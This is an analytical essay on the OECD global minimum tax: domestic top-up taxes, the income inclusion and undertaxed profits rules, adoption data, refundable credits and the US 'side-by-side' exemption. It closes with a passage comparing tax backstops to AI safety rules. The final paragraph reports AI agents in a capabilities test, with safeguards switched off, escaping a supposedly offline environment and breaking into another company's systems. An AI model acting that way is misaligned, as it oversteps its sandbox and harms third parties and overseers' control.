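Cui also argues that the UTPR does little to make Z adopt a QDMTT. In his example, a group invests only where it can earn at least 10%. A $100 project in Z earns $9, so Z adds a tax break worth $1. The group also has a project in X that earns $12, and X charges $1 under the UTPR because of the tax break in Z. The group now does better to stay out of Z, keep its full $12 in X and earn 10% somewhere else. If Z withdraws the tax break, the project earns only 9%, so the group still stays out. Z loses the project either way, so it would gain nothing by adopting a QDMTT.

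If the project in X earned only $10, the group might abandon it and invest in Z and a third country that has no UTPR. A QDMTT raises money for Z only when the projects in both countries earn comfortably more than the group requires. In that case, Cui says, Z could already have taxed its project without driving it away, so the UTPR gives Z no new opportunity.

This last step does not apply to profit that can move. A patent can earn the same large return on any island. Before the UTPR, an island that taxed the patent company would have lost it to another island, however profitable the patent was. If X and Y charge the top-up wherever the patent is held, the group saves nothing by moving it, and the island can tax the company without losing it. Cui's examples fit a factory that would not exist without a tax break better than they fit the profit shifted on paper that first worried governments.

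### What governments are trying to achieve

Cui's case against the IIR also depends on the assumption that governments try to maximise national income. He defends this assumption partly by pointing out that supporters of the tax also appeal to national self-interest. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, warned, for example, that countries which stayed out would "leave money on the table for other countries to collect". Cui thinks it implausible that the German government would want €1.7 to 1.9 billion of revenue from its own companies if Germany lost more than that to foreign treasuries as a result.

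But a finance ministry may well care more about its budget than about the worldwide profit of its companies' shareholders. The ifo Institute's *OECD Reform of Corporate Taxes Brings Germany Additional Revenue* (2023) gives an estimate, made for the German finance ministry, that the minimum tax would bring in €1.5 to 1.7 billion a year. Florian Neumeier, one of the two economists behind the estimates Cui uses, called Germany "a beneficiary" of the wider reform, though a moderate one. Neumeier was counting revenue, while Cui uses similar figures to calculate a loss of billions in national income.

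U loses less if foreigners own part of the group, and Devereux notes that large multinationals tend to have shareholders all over the world. If residents of U own only half of the group in the example, a QDMTT in Z costs U €4 million instead of €8 million. With an IIR and no QDMTT, U would gain €4 million at the expense of the foreign shareholders. But if Z collects all the top-up tax, U would still be better off without a floor.

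The main benefit missing from these tables is less tax competition. If hosts can no longer offer a zero rate, high-tax countries may be able to keep or raise their own rates. Kimberly Clausing, an economist who worked at the US Treasury under Biden, has argued that this matters more than the revenue an IIR collects directly. She argued that host countries were always free to tax the profit, so a headquarters country has no grounds to complain when they do. Cui replies that hosts did not tax it before the floor because they were competing for it. He adds that 15% is still well below the rate in many headquarters countries, so companies will still gain from shifting profits. Rich countries also have better ways to raise revenue, such as personal income tax.

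Devereux cites evidence that governments respond to one another's tax rates, so some relief from tax competition is likely. Neither he nor Cui estimates how much that relief would be worth to a headquarters country, so it can't yet be compared with the loss Cui describes.

Governments' choices only partly fit Cui's theory. Germany, France, Britain, Japan and Canada chose to adopt an IIR, and Cui concedes that they may not have been maximising national income. He suggests that they may have been cooperating towards a common goal or making a mistake. Mason's earlier account already included such a goal. She wrote that the design works because the countries with the most parent companies currently want less tax competition, even if they have to give up some of their own tax incentives. A later government may not share that preference.

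### Who maintains a backstop that raises no money

Devereux raises a problem that would remain even if Cui were wrong. If Z and U collect the tax because of the threat of the UTPR, X and Y collect little or nothing, but they still have to pass the UTPR, keep it up to date and administer it. X and Y might each prefer to save the expense and rely on the other.

Suppose that X and Y each gain €2 million a year from reduced profit shifting as long as at least one of them has a UTPR, and that keeping one costs €0.5 million. If Y keeps its rule, X saves €0.5 million by not having one. If Y repeals, X does better to keep its own, because it pays €0.5 million to protect a gain of €2 million. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, one country would still have a reason to act alone. The outlook is worse if many countries share the task and no single repeal makes a noticeable difference, because each can then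 save the cost without losing the benefit, until too few are left. Devereux is somewhat reassured that only a few large countries are needed, and he expects at least some of them to keep the rule if the costs are small.

A country has more to lose when it has to use the UTPR. The charge falls on companies in X, and Cui warns that X may lose investments that were barely profitable. X would at least have revenue to set against this loss, including Y's share if Y had repealed its rule. The headquarters country might also retaliate. Devereux thought this unlikely in 2022, but the United States later made the risk real.

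In EU member states that are bound to apply the UTPR, the backstop rests on a legal obligation that the EU's institutions can enforce, so it is not strictly self-enforcing. These states cannot drop the UTPR merely to save money. While the member states were still negotiating the directive, Mason warned that using one undermined the whole design. Willing countries could have enacted the rules without waiting for the others, but the directive needed unanimity, and first Poland and then Hungary held it up by threatening a veto. Now that the directive has passed, the same requirement protects it, because any change would again need every government's consent.

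The incentive to adopt is therefore conditional. If several large economies keep a UTPR, and multinationals earn enough there for the charge to matter, a host country that stays out cannot keep mobile profit untaxed, so it does better to collect the top-up itself. A headquarters country has the same reason to tax low-taxed profit at home, but a weaker reason to adopt an IIR. This assumes that the large economies care enough about reducing tax competition to keep a rule that brings them almost no revenue when other countries collect the tax themselves, and to apply it when those countries do not.

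## How widely has the tax been adopted, and where does competition continue?

According to the incentive argument, the domestic top-up tax (QDMTT) should spread furthest, because it lets a host country collect tax that would otherwise go to another country. So far it has. By 2026, 62 countries and territories had a QDMTT, compared with 47 that had an income inclusion rule (IIR) and 33 that had an undertaxed profits rule (UTPR).

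Koch, Ostermann and Spengel (2026) compiled these counts for the German research institute ZEW in *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation*, cross-checking trackers from three accounting firms and the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. They found information on 218 of the 223 tax systems they studied. Of these, 155, including the United States, China and India, had none of the three taxes.

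| Tax | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | EU members, 2026 | Others, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDMTT | 35 | 54 | 62 | 23 | 39 |
| IIR | 32 | 46 | 47 | 22 | 25 |
| UTPR | 0 | 31 | 33 | 22 | 11 |

The last two columns divide the study's country list by EU membership. The EU's 2022 directive requires member states to have an IIR and a UTPR, although five that have few parent companies have used an option to delay. EU members therefore make up two-thirds of the countries with a UTPR. More than half of the countries with an IIR are outside the EU, which means that many governments freely chose to adopt a tax that Cui expected headquarters countries to avoid.

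Although few, the thirty-three include every G7 country except the United States. Devereux thought a group of about this size would be enough to support the whole arrangement. The arrangement has less power over Chinese multinationals, because none of the five places that receive the most Chinese investment abroad has a UTPR. The carmaker BYD set aside about €1.2 million for top-up taxes in 2024, or 0.02% of its profit. Some Chinese multinationals may owe little because they already pay enough tax. Tencent and Alibaba both report worldwide tax rates above 15%, though these averages can hide low rates in particular countries.

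The OECD's *Global minimum tax* (2026) gives a lower count, with 50 domestic top-up taxes and 44 IIRs that had passed the first check for qualified status by May 2026. A law missing from the OECD's central record may still qualify, because the record lists only completed checks. Koch and colleagues' list omits Oman's domestic tax, which the OECD has recognised. It also treats Bermuda as having none of the three taxes, although Bermuda introduced a 15% corporation tax in 2025 that applies only to groups with revenue above €750 million. More countries are still adopting the tax, as Ata reported in *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027* (2026).

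### What low-tax hosts did, and why

Koch and colleagues class 22 places as tax havens because each appears on at least two of four published lists. Fourteen of them have a QDMTT, including Ireland, Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong.

Ireland has all three taxes. EU law required the IIR and the UTPR but left the QDMTT to each member state. Switzerland, Singapore and Hong Kong had no such obligation, and each chose a QDMTT and an IIR but no UTPR. Singapore's headline rate is 17% and Hong Kong's is 16.5%, so a top-up arises there only when exemptions or incentives bring a group's effective rate below 15%.

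Switzerland's stated reason, that it might as well collect the money itself, is the one the incentive argument predicts. Singapore's government has put more weight on investment. In its 2026 budget statement, it stressed that tax incentives still matter for attracting foreign companies and announced changes to make them fit the new rules. The United Arab Emirates introduced its first general corporation tax in June 2023, at 9%, and linked that reform to support for the minimum tax. It added a QDMTT in 2025.

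Ireland's finance minister, Simon Harris, credited the 15% rate with part of the growth in corporation tax revenue in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). His remarks show that the government welcomes the revenue, but not that it adopted the tax to raise it.

### Whether other countries' rules made the difference

If the incentive argument is right, hosts should be more likely to have a QDMTT when their main investors have an IIR. Koch and colleagues tested this on 104 countries, controlling for each country's tax rate, economic size and investment flows. When the share of a country's ten largest investor countries with an IIR was 10 percentage points higher, the country was 7.7 percentage points more likely to have a QDMTT. Countries with lower headline tax rates were also more likely to have one.

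EU membership may also explain the first result. European countries invest heavily in one another, and the same directive led most of them to legislate at about the same time. The regression does not adjust for EU membership, so it may partly measure that shared decision. It also shows no comparable link with UTPRs in investor countries. This is little evidence about whether the UTPR works as a threat, because every country with a UTPR also has an IIR and the two effects are hard to separate.

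Malta gives clearer evidence of the incentive. It taxes companies at 35% but refunds up to six-sevenths of that to shareholders, which can leave an effective rate of 5%. Malta is one of the five EU members that delayed the new taxes, but in September 2025 it began letting companies choose a final tax of 15% with no refund. A company would have little reason to choose 15% over 5% unless it expected to pay the difference in another country. Nigeria, which like Kenya refused to join the October 2021 statement, now also has a QDMTT.

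Like Barbados, the Bahamas at first applied its tax only conditionally, in 2024 (PwC, *OECD attempts to address global minimum tax compliance concerns*). The Inclusive Framework has since made such targeting less useful. Under guidance described in Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026), a tax that applies only when another country's IIR or UTPR would reach the group generally does not count towards the effective tax rate.

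Few countries outside the EU adopted the UTPR, perhaps because they wanted to avoid trade disputes. Tax Foundation's *Pillar Two Implementation in Europe, 2024* argues that European countries that negotiate trade agreements on their own have more reason to avoid taxes that could provoke retaliation. That fits Switzerland's decision not to adopt a UTPR, but it fits less well with the Swiss IIR, which the Tax Foundation also considers a possible cause of disputes.

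Several of the purest havens, including the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, still have none of the three taxes. This is roughly what one would expect from Noked's reasoning for places with little real activity. But Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, which also had a zero headline rate, adopted both a QDMTT and an IIR.

### Headline rates since the agreement

The study also tracked headline tax rates in 211 tax systems from 2015 to 2025. The OECD average fell from 24.7% to 23.3% by 2021, then rose to 24.2% by 2025. The average for the havens rose from 13.3% to 14.6% after 2021. Koch and colleagues caution that the minimum tax may not have caused these increases, because governments also needed money after the pandemic.

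Small economies account for much of the rise among low-tax countries. In 17 places with a rate below 15% in 2021 and a GDP below $10 billion, the average rate rose from 3.4% to 6.0%. Four of them account for more than nine-tenths of that increase. Bermuda and the Maldives went from zero to 15%, Montenegro from 9% to 15%, and Gibraltar from 10% to 15%.

Larger low-tax countries mostly kept their rates. Ireland stayed at 12.5%, Hungary at 9%, and Bulgaria and Qatar at 10%. All four collect the top-up from large groups through a QDMTT.

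### How a group can still pay less than 15%

The allowance for payroll and assets lets a group with real operations pay less than 15% of its total profit in a country. Governments can reduce the bill further with subsidies that the rules count as income.

An ordinary tax credit lowers the tax counted in the effective rate. The rules instead count a qualified refundable tax credit as extra income and do not subtract it from the tax. The government must pay out this kind of credit in cash, or an equivalent, within a set period if the company cannot use it against tax. The rules treat certain credits that companies can sell in a similar way.

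Suppose country Z from the earlier example raises its ordinary tax to 20%. The subsidiary there has a profit of €100 million, so it owes €20 million before credits. Z then gives it a credit of €10 million. The subsidiary's allowance is €20 million. The amounts below are in millions of euros.

| | Ordinary credit | Refundable credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tax counted | 20 − 10 = 10 | 20 |
| Profit counted | 100 | 100 + 10 = 110 |
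| Effective tax rate | 10% | 18.2% |
| Top-up tax | 5% × 80 = 4 | 0 |
| Company's net payment | 10 + 4 = 14 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

Z gives up the same €10 million in both cases, but only the ordinary credit triggers a top-up. An ordinary credit of more than €5 million would push the effective rate below 15%. A refundable credit could reach about €33 million, because €20 million of tax is still 15% of €133 million of income. Z would then pay the company €13 million more than it collected, and no other country could charge a top-up.

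Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore have introduced or redesigned credits to get the better treatment. Koch and colleagues compared the older kind of incentive, a reduced tax rate on income from patents, in 32 tax systems in 2020 and 2024. They found few changes, even though a top-up tax can now cancel much of the benefit.

The rules favour refundable credits, which rich countries can provide most easily. These credits cost a government cash, while a tax holiday only gives up future revenue. Poorer countries have often relied on tax holidays and may be unable to afford to replace them with credits.

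In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework became more generous towards incentives tied to real activity by creating a safe harbour that can remove top-up tax caused by certain spending-based incentives, according to Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors*. One example is the American research credit when a foreign group's US subsidiary claims it. If Z's ordinary credit rewarded research spending and qualified in full, the €4 million top-up in the table would disappear.

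### Whether there is now a real floor

The economist Alan Cole thinks these subsidies could defeat the tax without any country openly breaking the agreement. His Tax Foundation paper, *The Fatal Flaw of Pillar Two*, describes a haven that charges $24 on a profit of $100 and returns $20 as a subsidy. The rules count the subsidy as income, so the tax rate is 20% ($24 on $120), although the haven keeps only $4. Cole points to Bermuda, whose government promised refundable credits "to maintain Bermuda's attractiveness" when it proposed its 15% tax.

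Bermuda's credit for multinational insurers does not quite prove his case, because it depends partly on employment and partly on spending. It would offer little to a company that holds patents and employs nobody. The subsidy would have to grow with profit to recreate the old haven for such a company. A government that tied the subsidy to the top-up would also risk losing qualified status. Koch and colleagues conclude that the minimum tax restricts the shifting of profit on paper much more than it restricts competition for factories and staff.

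The Oxford tax lawyer John Vella is also sceptical, calling the effect "at best, mixed" in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation* (2025), because countries still tax multinationals broadly where their activities and assets are. Countries therefore still gain by attracting those activities and assets. The minimum tax tries to contain that incentive but does not remove it.

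Tim Sarson (2026) takes a more favourable view in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump’s exemption*, a newspaper column written just after the January 2026 agreement. He listed four ways the tax could have collapsed, including looser rules on incentives that would leave 15% as a minimum in name only, and judged that none had happened yet. Most of the first payments were not yet due, so he could not cite money collected as evidence.

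Companies in Ireland had until 30 June 2026 to file their first top-up tax returns and pay what they owed for 2024, according to the Irish tax authority, Revenue (2026). The government expects top-up taxes to bring in about €2 billion in 2026 and had collected most of it by the end of October, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). It tentatively expects €5 billion in 2027, when a few companies will pay for two tax periods, and about €3 billion a year after that. For comparison, Ireland collected €34.7 billion of corporation tax in the first eleven months of 2026. Daryl Hanberry, a tax partner at Deloitte, also put the top-up at around €2 billion but warned that the exact share was uncertain.

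Much of the money comes from American groups. Apple's main Irish company included $1.4 billion of top-up tax in its $11.5 billion tax charge for the year to September 2025, and the Irish arm of the drug company Regeneron reported $120 million for 2025. The minimum tax has raised what some of the world's largest companies pay in a country that kept its 12.5% rate. But Ireland is an easy case, because it needed to add only a few percentage points and companies have substantial real operations there. Its receipts also cannot show whether groups have stopped shifting profit there.

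The Cayman Islands receive about 6% of American direct investment abroad and have no QDMTT. American groups can now opt out of the IIR and the UTPR, so no country can use any of the three taxes to collect a top-up on the profit these groups declare there. Only the United States' own minimum tax still applies to that profit.

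## What happened when the United States rejected the backstop?

American groups gained the right to opt out after a year in which the United States threatened to tax other countries' companies. The dispute was mainly about the undertaxed profits rule (UTPR), the backstop that lets countries where a group operates collect top-up tax that no other country has collected.

The UTPR can apply to profit earned inside the United States, where Congress rewards research and investment with tax credits. Morris, a witness before the Senate Finance Committee, warned that foreign governments could use the rule to tax away the benefit of nonrefundable credits. In the running example, tax breaks in country U cut the parent company's effective rate to 11%, and countries X and Y may then collect €6 million. If U is the United States, part of the revenue it gives up to encourage research goes to foreign treasuries.

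Morris also complained that other countries' domestic top-up taxes (QDMTTs) take priority over the American minimum tax on foreign profit, which could cost the US Treasury money. House Republicans were already threatening to retaliate. In May 2023, as Cui recounts, they introduced a bill against foreign governments whose minimum taxes they considered "extraterritorial" and "discriminatory".

### May a country tax profit earned elsewhere?

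A country needs a sufficient connection with a company to tax it. Devereux describes two accepted kinds: the company is resident in the country, or the profit arises there. A QDMTT relies on where the profit arises, because Z taxes profit that arises in Z. The income inclusion rule (IIR) relies on residence, because U taxes a parent company resident in U on the profit of its subsidiaries.

The UTPR is harder to classify. X taxes a company resident in X, but the amount depends on profit earned in Z or U by other companies in the group, even if the resident company doesn't own them. The Tax Foundation objects that this reverses the old practice. Germany could tax a German parent on the income of its small foreign subsidiaries, but the subsidiaries' host countries had no claim on the parent's income. Under the UTPR, a country where a group has only a "toehold" can claim a share of the tax on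 the whole group's profit.

Suppose the subsidiary in X earns €20 million and pays €5 million in tax at X's 25% rate. If Z and U collect none of the top-up, X's share is €5 million on the profit in Z and €3.75 million on the profit in U. To raise that €8.75 million, X denies the subsidiary €35 million of deductions. The subsidiary then pays €13.75 million in total, or 69% of its own profit, although nothing about its business in X has changed.

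Defenders reply that X is still taxing only its own resident. Tax treaties limit a country in certain respects but otherwise leave it free to decide what to tax and how, and countries often refuse deductions for policy reasons. Law professors Shay and Christians (2023) argue in *The Consistency of Pillar 2 UTPR With U.S. Bilateral Tax Treaties* that the rule is consistent with the treaties the United States has signed. The OECD maintains that the rules were designed to be compatible with its own model treaty and the United Nations model.

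The defence supports X's right to tax the subsidiary at all, but it is weaker on the amount. If residence alone is enough, X could seemingly add tax on any foreign profit it liked to a local company's bill. Defenders can answer that the common rules limit the amount, and that members of the Inclusive Framework agreed in 2021 to let one another apply them. But that consent was political, and the United States withdrew it in January 2025.

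### From threat to agreement

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump signed a presidential memorandum titled *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to notify the OECD that the Biden administration's commitments had "no force or effect" in the United States unless Congress adopted them. This changed little in American law, because Congress had never enacted the rules.

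It also could not stop X and Y from charging American groups. Trump therefore gave the Treasury 60 days to identify foreign taxes that were extraterritorial or fell disproportionately on American companies, and to propose responses.

The House of Representatives then passed a retaliatory tax, section 899, as part of the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have raised American taxes on multinationals from countries with taxes such as the UTPR. Meijburg's *G7 Statement on global minimum taxes* (2025) notes that critics called it the "revenge tax".

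Devereux had recognised in 2022 that American retaliation could undo the UTPR, although he thought it unlikely. The threat of retaliation can make X better off dropping the rule. Suppose the group in the example is the only American group in X, so X can collect at most €8.75 million from it, while section 899 would cost X's own companies €10 million a year in the United States. The threat also makes it more tempting to leave enforcement to others, because only countries that keep the rule face retaliation.

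The other G7 governments chose to negotiate. On 26 June 2025, the US Treasury announced an agreement, and two days later the G7 (2025) published its terms. American groups would be fully excluded from the IIR and the UTPR on their domestic and foreign profit because they already faced minimum taxes at home. The governments would address any "substantial risks" of unfair competition or new profit shifting. They would also simplify the rules and consider better treatment for non-refundable credits tied to real activity, whose treatment Morris had raised as a problem.

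The G7 called the removal of section 899 "crucial" to this understanding. Mondaq's *G7 and US Treasury announce agreement on Pillar Two and Section 899* describes the Senate's decision to delete the section as a response to the agreement. The budget law took effect in July without the section.

The G7 could not amend the common rules by itself, so the exemption went to the Inclusive Framework. The negotiators had a deadline because a temporary safe harbour, which protected profit in the parent's own country from the UTPR, expired at the end of 2025. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals from most Pillar Two global* (2026) reports that the United States was keen to avoid a gap in that protection. On 5 January 2026, the 147 members agreed on a "side-by-side" package, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax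 package* (2026).

### What the exemption covers

A group can opt out if its ultimate parent is in a country whose tax system the Inclusive Framework has recognised. The top-up under the IIR and the UTPR then counts as zero for all its operations, at home and abroad. This also blocks an IIR in a country such as H, where a holding company sits between the parent and its subsidiaries. The exemption applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. The United States was initially the only recognised country.

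The table shows the effect of the choice in the running example if U is the United States and H has no IIR. The amounts are in millions of euros and exclude any tax that the United States collects itself.

| | Z collects | X and Y collect if the group stays in | X and Y collect if it opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z has a QDMTT | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Z has no QDMTT | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Z's domestic tax is unaffected. Z also cannot exempt American groups to attract them, because a domestic tax that exempts groups using the opt-out loses its qualified status.

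The law firm Mayer Brown points out several limits to the exemption. American groups remain subject to the full rules for 2024 and 2025, except for the temporary protection of their domestic profit in 2025. A group with a foreign parent cannot use the exemption just because it owns a holding company in the United States. Groups that opt out must still file part of the standard return and calculate their QDMTT in each country that charges one, so opting out reduces their tax more than their paperwork.

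### How the American system qualified

To qualify, a country must have an eligible tax system for domestic profit and another for foreign profit. The domestic system has to meet three conditions:

- The nominal corporation tax rate is at least 20%, after any general reliefs. A 20% tax that let every company deduct a quarter of its income would count as 15% and fail.
- The country has a QDMTT, or an alternative minimum tax of at least 15% based on profit in companies' accounts. The minimum tax has to cover a substantial part of the total income of large groups there.
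- There is no material risk that large groups based in the country will pay less than 15% on their overall domestic profit.

For foreign profit, the country must tax a broad range of income, whether or not subsidiaries pay it out as dividends. It must have substantial measures against profit shifting, and there must again be no material risk of an overall rate below 15%. It must also credit QDMTTs on the same terms as other foreign income taxes.

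These conditions are looser than those for qualified status, which requires a national law to reproduce the common rules closely enough to give the same results. The Inclusive Framework judges the American system as a whole, over time, rather than checking each group. A group could therefore pay less than 15% without putting the country's status at risk.

The biggest difference is that the American tax on foreign profit, now 14%, uses a worldwide average instead of a separate calculation for each country (Goldstein 2026, *Despite US exemptions, the show goes on for a global minimum corporate*). Suppose an American group earns €100 million in Z, taxed at 5%, and €100 million in X, taxed at 25%. Its average foreign rate is 15%, so the American minimum would add nothing. The common rules calculate Z's rate separately and produce the €8 million top-up. Under the American system, high taxes in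 X let the group keep the benefit of the low rate in Z.

In its *Keynote address to EU Tax Symposium* (March 2026), the OECD insisted that the agreement exempts no multinational from minimum taxation. It described the American system as robust and complementary, and noted that the earlier American tax had inspired the global one. The claim that no multinational is exempt is fair if minimum taxation means a minimum on a group's total profit, but the floor that members agreed on in 2021 applies in each country separately.

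Daniel Bunn and Alan Cole of the Tax Foundation defend the exemption in Bloomberg Government's *US Tax Carveout Is a Good Step Toward Needed Cross-Border Work* (2026). They argue that the American system is broadly no more generous than the common rules, because it combines a 21% domestic rate with a separate 15% minimum tax on accounting profit and limits interest deductions more strictly. In their view, applying the common rules as well would create large compliance costs and raise little extra tax.

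Their argument is more convincing for a group's total tax than for its tax in each country. Ireland expects billions from its domestic top-up tax (QDMTT), much of it from American companies. Those companies may pay well over 15% on average and still have a lot of profit taxed below that rate in some countries. If such a country has no QDMTT, the exemption can make a large difference to the tax owed on that profit.

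### Turning the exemption into law

Countries that had adopted the minimum tax committed to enacting the exemption, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The Inclusive Framework expects them to backdate it to the start of 2026. A country that cannot do so for constitutional reasons must act as soon as practical, and may keep charging the UTPR in the meantime.

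The package limits what a late country can collect. Under the normal formula, if Y dropped its UTPR, X's share would rise from 62.5% to 100%. But if Y enacts the exemption before X does, X's share stays capped at 62.5%, so X gains nothing from other countries acting first. X could collect €3.75 million of the €6 million top-up on profit in the United States, and no country would collect the rest.

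Britain soon signalled that it would adopt parts of the package, and the European Commission confirmed that the package applies under the EU's directive. By March 2026, EU members were beginning to implement the exemption. The unanimity requirement that makes the directive hard to repeal had not prevented the exemption.

The Inclusive Framework will finish a review, or "stocktake", by 2029. The review will look at how many countries have QDMTTs, whether groups have moved their parent companies, and whether more profit is appearing in low-tax countries without a QDMTT. Members have promised to act on any substantial risk they find, but have not said what they would do.

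The United States must report any material change to its tax system, such as a lower corporation tax rate, within three months. Mayer Brown infers that American eligibility for the exemption depends on Congress keeping the alternative minimum tax, or something similar, and not cutting the ordinary rate too far. Even if Congress did otherwise, the exemption would not lapse automatically, because the members have agreed only to "consider the best path forward". If they decide by consensus, as they did in January, the United States will have a say in whether it keeps its exemption.

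### Who else can qualify?

Other countries can apply for the same status. The Inclusive Framework planned to assess existing tax systems by mid-2026 and will take further requests in 2027 or 2028. A narrower exemption protects profit in the parent's own country from the UTPR but leaves foreign profit subject to the rules. Manal Corwin, a senior OECD official, expected a "handful" of countries to seek it, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Expects Requests for US-Like Exemption From Global Tax* (2026).

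Brazil applied under the side-by-side framework and was still waiting for an answer in April, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Brazil Seeks OECD Approval for Global Minimum Tax Exemptions* (2026). In July, Koch and colleagues still described the United States as the only country covered.

Brazil's case for an exemption looks strong on the merits. *We Are in Antarctica*, a post on Leiden University's GlobTaxGov blog, argues that Brazil taxes its companies' foreign profit more heavily than either the common rules or the American system would. When Brazil enacted its QDMTT, its Congress gave the government six months to propose a reform of its older tax on foreign profit, and many expected an IIR to replace it. An exemption would give Brazil a reason to keep the old tax.

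The decision should help show how much the criteria matter. If Brazil meets them and is refused, it will be hard to avoid concluding that the United States qualified because of its power to retaliate. If Brazil succeeds, other governments may design their own minimum taxes to earn the same treatment. Koch and colleagues warn that such taxes may be less effective than the common rules.

### A failed backstop or a workable settlement?

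The UTPR was supposed to make it pointless for a large headquarters country to stay out of the common rules. The United States stayed out, and its groups are now exempt from both the UTPR and the IIR. It did not have to adopt the rules or raise the tax on its companies' domestic profit to 15% in every case. The large economies that Devereux had relied on to maintain the backstop agreed to give it up for American groups before they had used it against those groups' domestic profit.

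Goldstein, who worked in the Biden administration, takes a more hopeful view. He thinks the exemption weakens the tax, but that American retaliation could have destroyed the whole project. Under the settlement, host countries still collect top-up tax from American groups, and governments gain experience with a system they can improve later.

The UTPR did give other governments something to bargain with. Washington is unlikely to have pushed so hard to remove the rule before the end of 2025 if it had expected to ignore the charge. In return for the exemption, the other governments avoided section 899 and kept an American commitment to credit QDMTTs. The United States has also raised its minimum tax on foreign profit to 14%, but this is weak evidence of a concession because the G7 statement describes the changes to American tax law as ones Congress was already considering.

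The settlement mostly preserved the part of the system that least needed American consent. Z can tax profit that arises in Z whether or not Washington approves, and a QDMTT avoids the legal objection to the UTPR. The backstop failed to bind the United States. It may have helped to protect the host countries' taxes as a bargaining threat, but nobody can say whether Washington would have attacked those taxes if the backstop had not existed.

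The exemption also weakens the reason for having a QDMTT. Z's reason was that another country would collect the €8 million if it did not. For an American group, the only other country that can now do so is the United States. If the group's average foreign rate is below the American minimum, Z still has a reason to collect, because the group can credit Z's tax against what it owes at home. If high taxes elsewhere lift the average above the minimum, a QDMTT adds to the group's total tax, and Z can attract its profit by not charging one. Koch and colleagues note that the package makes it more likely that some low-tax countries will do best without a QDMTT.

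The number of countries with a QDMTT was still rising in mid-2026. But many of those countries had legislated before the exemption, and they also host European and Japanese groups, to which the old threat still applies. A haven that depends mainly on American groups has much less reason to join.

Mayer Brown raises the possibility that some foreign groups will move their parent company to the United States to gain the exemption, the reverse of the usual inversion.

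## What could take the place of a top-up tax in an AI safety rule?

According to Cui, several American scholars who support the minimum tax have suggested that agreements in other fields, such as climate policy, could borrow its method of enforcement. Cui cites a Foreign Affairs essay by two law professors, *The Perils of the New Industrial Policy* (Kamin and Kysar, 2023), but the essay is more cautious. Kamin and Kysar praised the tax's backstop, saying that because of it "it truly doesn't pay for a country to stand outside the deal". They then looked for an "analogous solution" to the race among friendly countries to subsidise chips and electric cars. The remedies they proposed were coordinated subsidies and tariffs, and they did not suggest that one state should make up for what another had failed to do.

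Cui objects that nobody has worked out the wider suggestion in detail. He adds that if governments agreed to the tax for reasons specific to that negotiation, its success would be a poor guide to other agreements. Cui questions whether states have the right incentives, but an AI safety rule faces a problem even before incentives matter. A safety shortfall is the gap between what the floor requires and what a developer has done, and that gap is not a sum of money.

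### Why a payment does not close the gap

Let U now be the home state of a frontier developer, and X and Y states where people use its AI. In the tax example, X and Y collected €5 million and €3 million, which made up the whole shortfall, and it did not matter that this happened long after the group had earned the profit. Suppose instead that a safety floor requires the developer to test each new model for four dangers before release, and the developer tests for only two. X and Y could still charge the developer €8 million, but the model would remain untested for the other two dangers.

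The prospect of a charge may persuade the developer to run the tests, but a charge equal to the shortfall, which is enough for the tax, would be too small. If the missing tests cost €8 million and the charge is also €8 million, the developer has no financial reason to prefer testing to paying. That doesn't matter for a tax, because the group pays the minimum either way, but a safety rule fails whenever the developer chooses to pay. The charge therefore has to exceed everything the developer saves by skipping the tests, including the value of an earlier release. If X detects only half of all omissions, the charge has to be more than twice those savings. Such a charge is a penalty, and no common formula sets its amount.

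The table compares missing tax with three safety duties: testing a model before release, protecting its weights, and controlling models the developer uses internally. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Property | Missing tax | Testing before release | Protection of weights | Control of internal use |
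|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can states measure the gap? | Yes, from company accounts | Partly | Only with access to the developer's systems | Only with access to the developer's records |
| Can they divide it? | Yes | They can share out the tests | No | No |
| Can another state fill it? | Yes | Yes, with access to the model | Only for copies on its territory | No |
| Can one state credit what another has done? | Yes | Yes, if it trusts the results | Yes, if it trusts the audit | Yes, if it trusts the audit |
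| Does the state that acts gain? | It receives the money | It pays, and others share the findings | It pays, and others share the protection | It has no direct way to act |

Testing is the closest equivalent to the top-up tax. If the developer gave X's experts access to the model, the experts could run the two missing tests, and Y would not have to repeat them. X would then be a full backstop, because it would do what U had not done. But X would pay for the staff and computing, while Y would receive the findings free. Under the tax, by contrast, the state with the first claim keeps the money. X could charge the developer a fee, but it would make no profit if the fee only covered the cost of testing.

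The gap is also hard to measure, because there is no agreed figure for a model's safety comparable to the effective tax rate. X can check whether a test took place, but it has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, and two competent teams can disagree about that.

Countries can't divide up the work of protecting a model's weights. X might secure a data centre on its territory that holds a copy of the model, but a thief can still take the copy in U. Guarding some copies is worth much less if others are exposed, and better security after a theft doesn't bring the stolen copy back. By contrast, X's share of a top-up tax is worth collecting even if Y does nothing.

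Credit is the only property that carries over to all three duties. If U's authorities have tested a model or audited a developer's security, X and Y can accept the result instead of acting themselves. An order of claims is therefore still possible in principle, but it would lack the tax revenue that gives each state a reason to take its turn.

### Harm before any sale

In July 2026, AI agents run by the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' true abilities, and the test environment was supposed to have no internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributed much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally. The company had not intended the attack, which it called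 a byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test problems.

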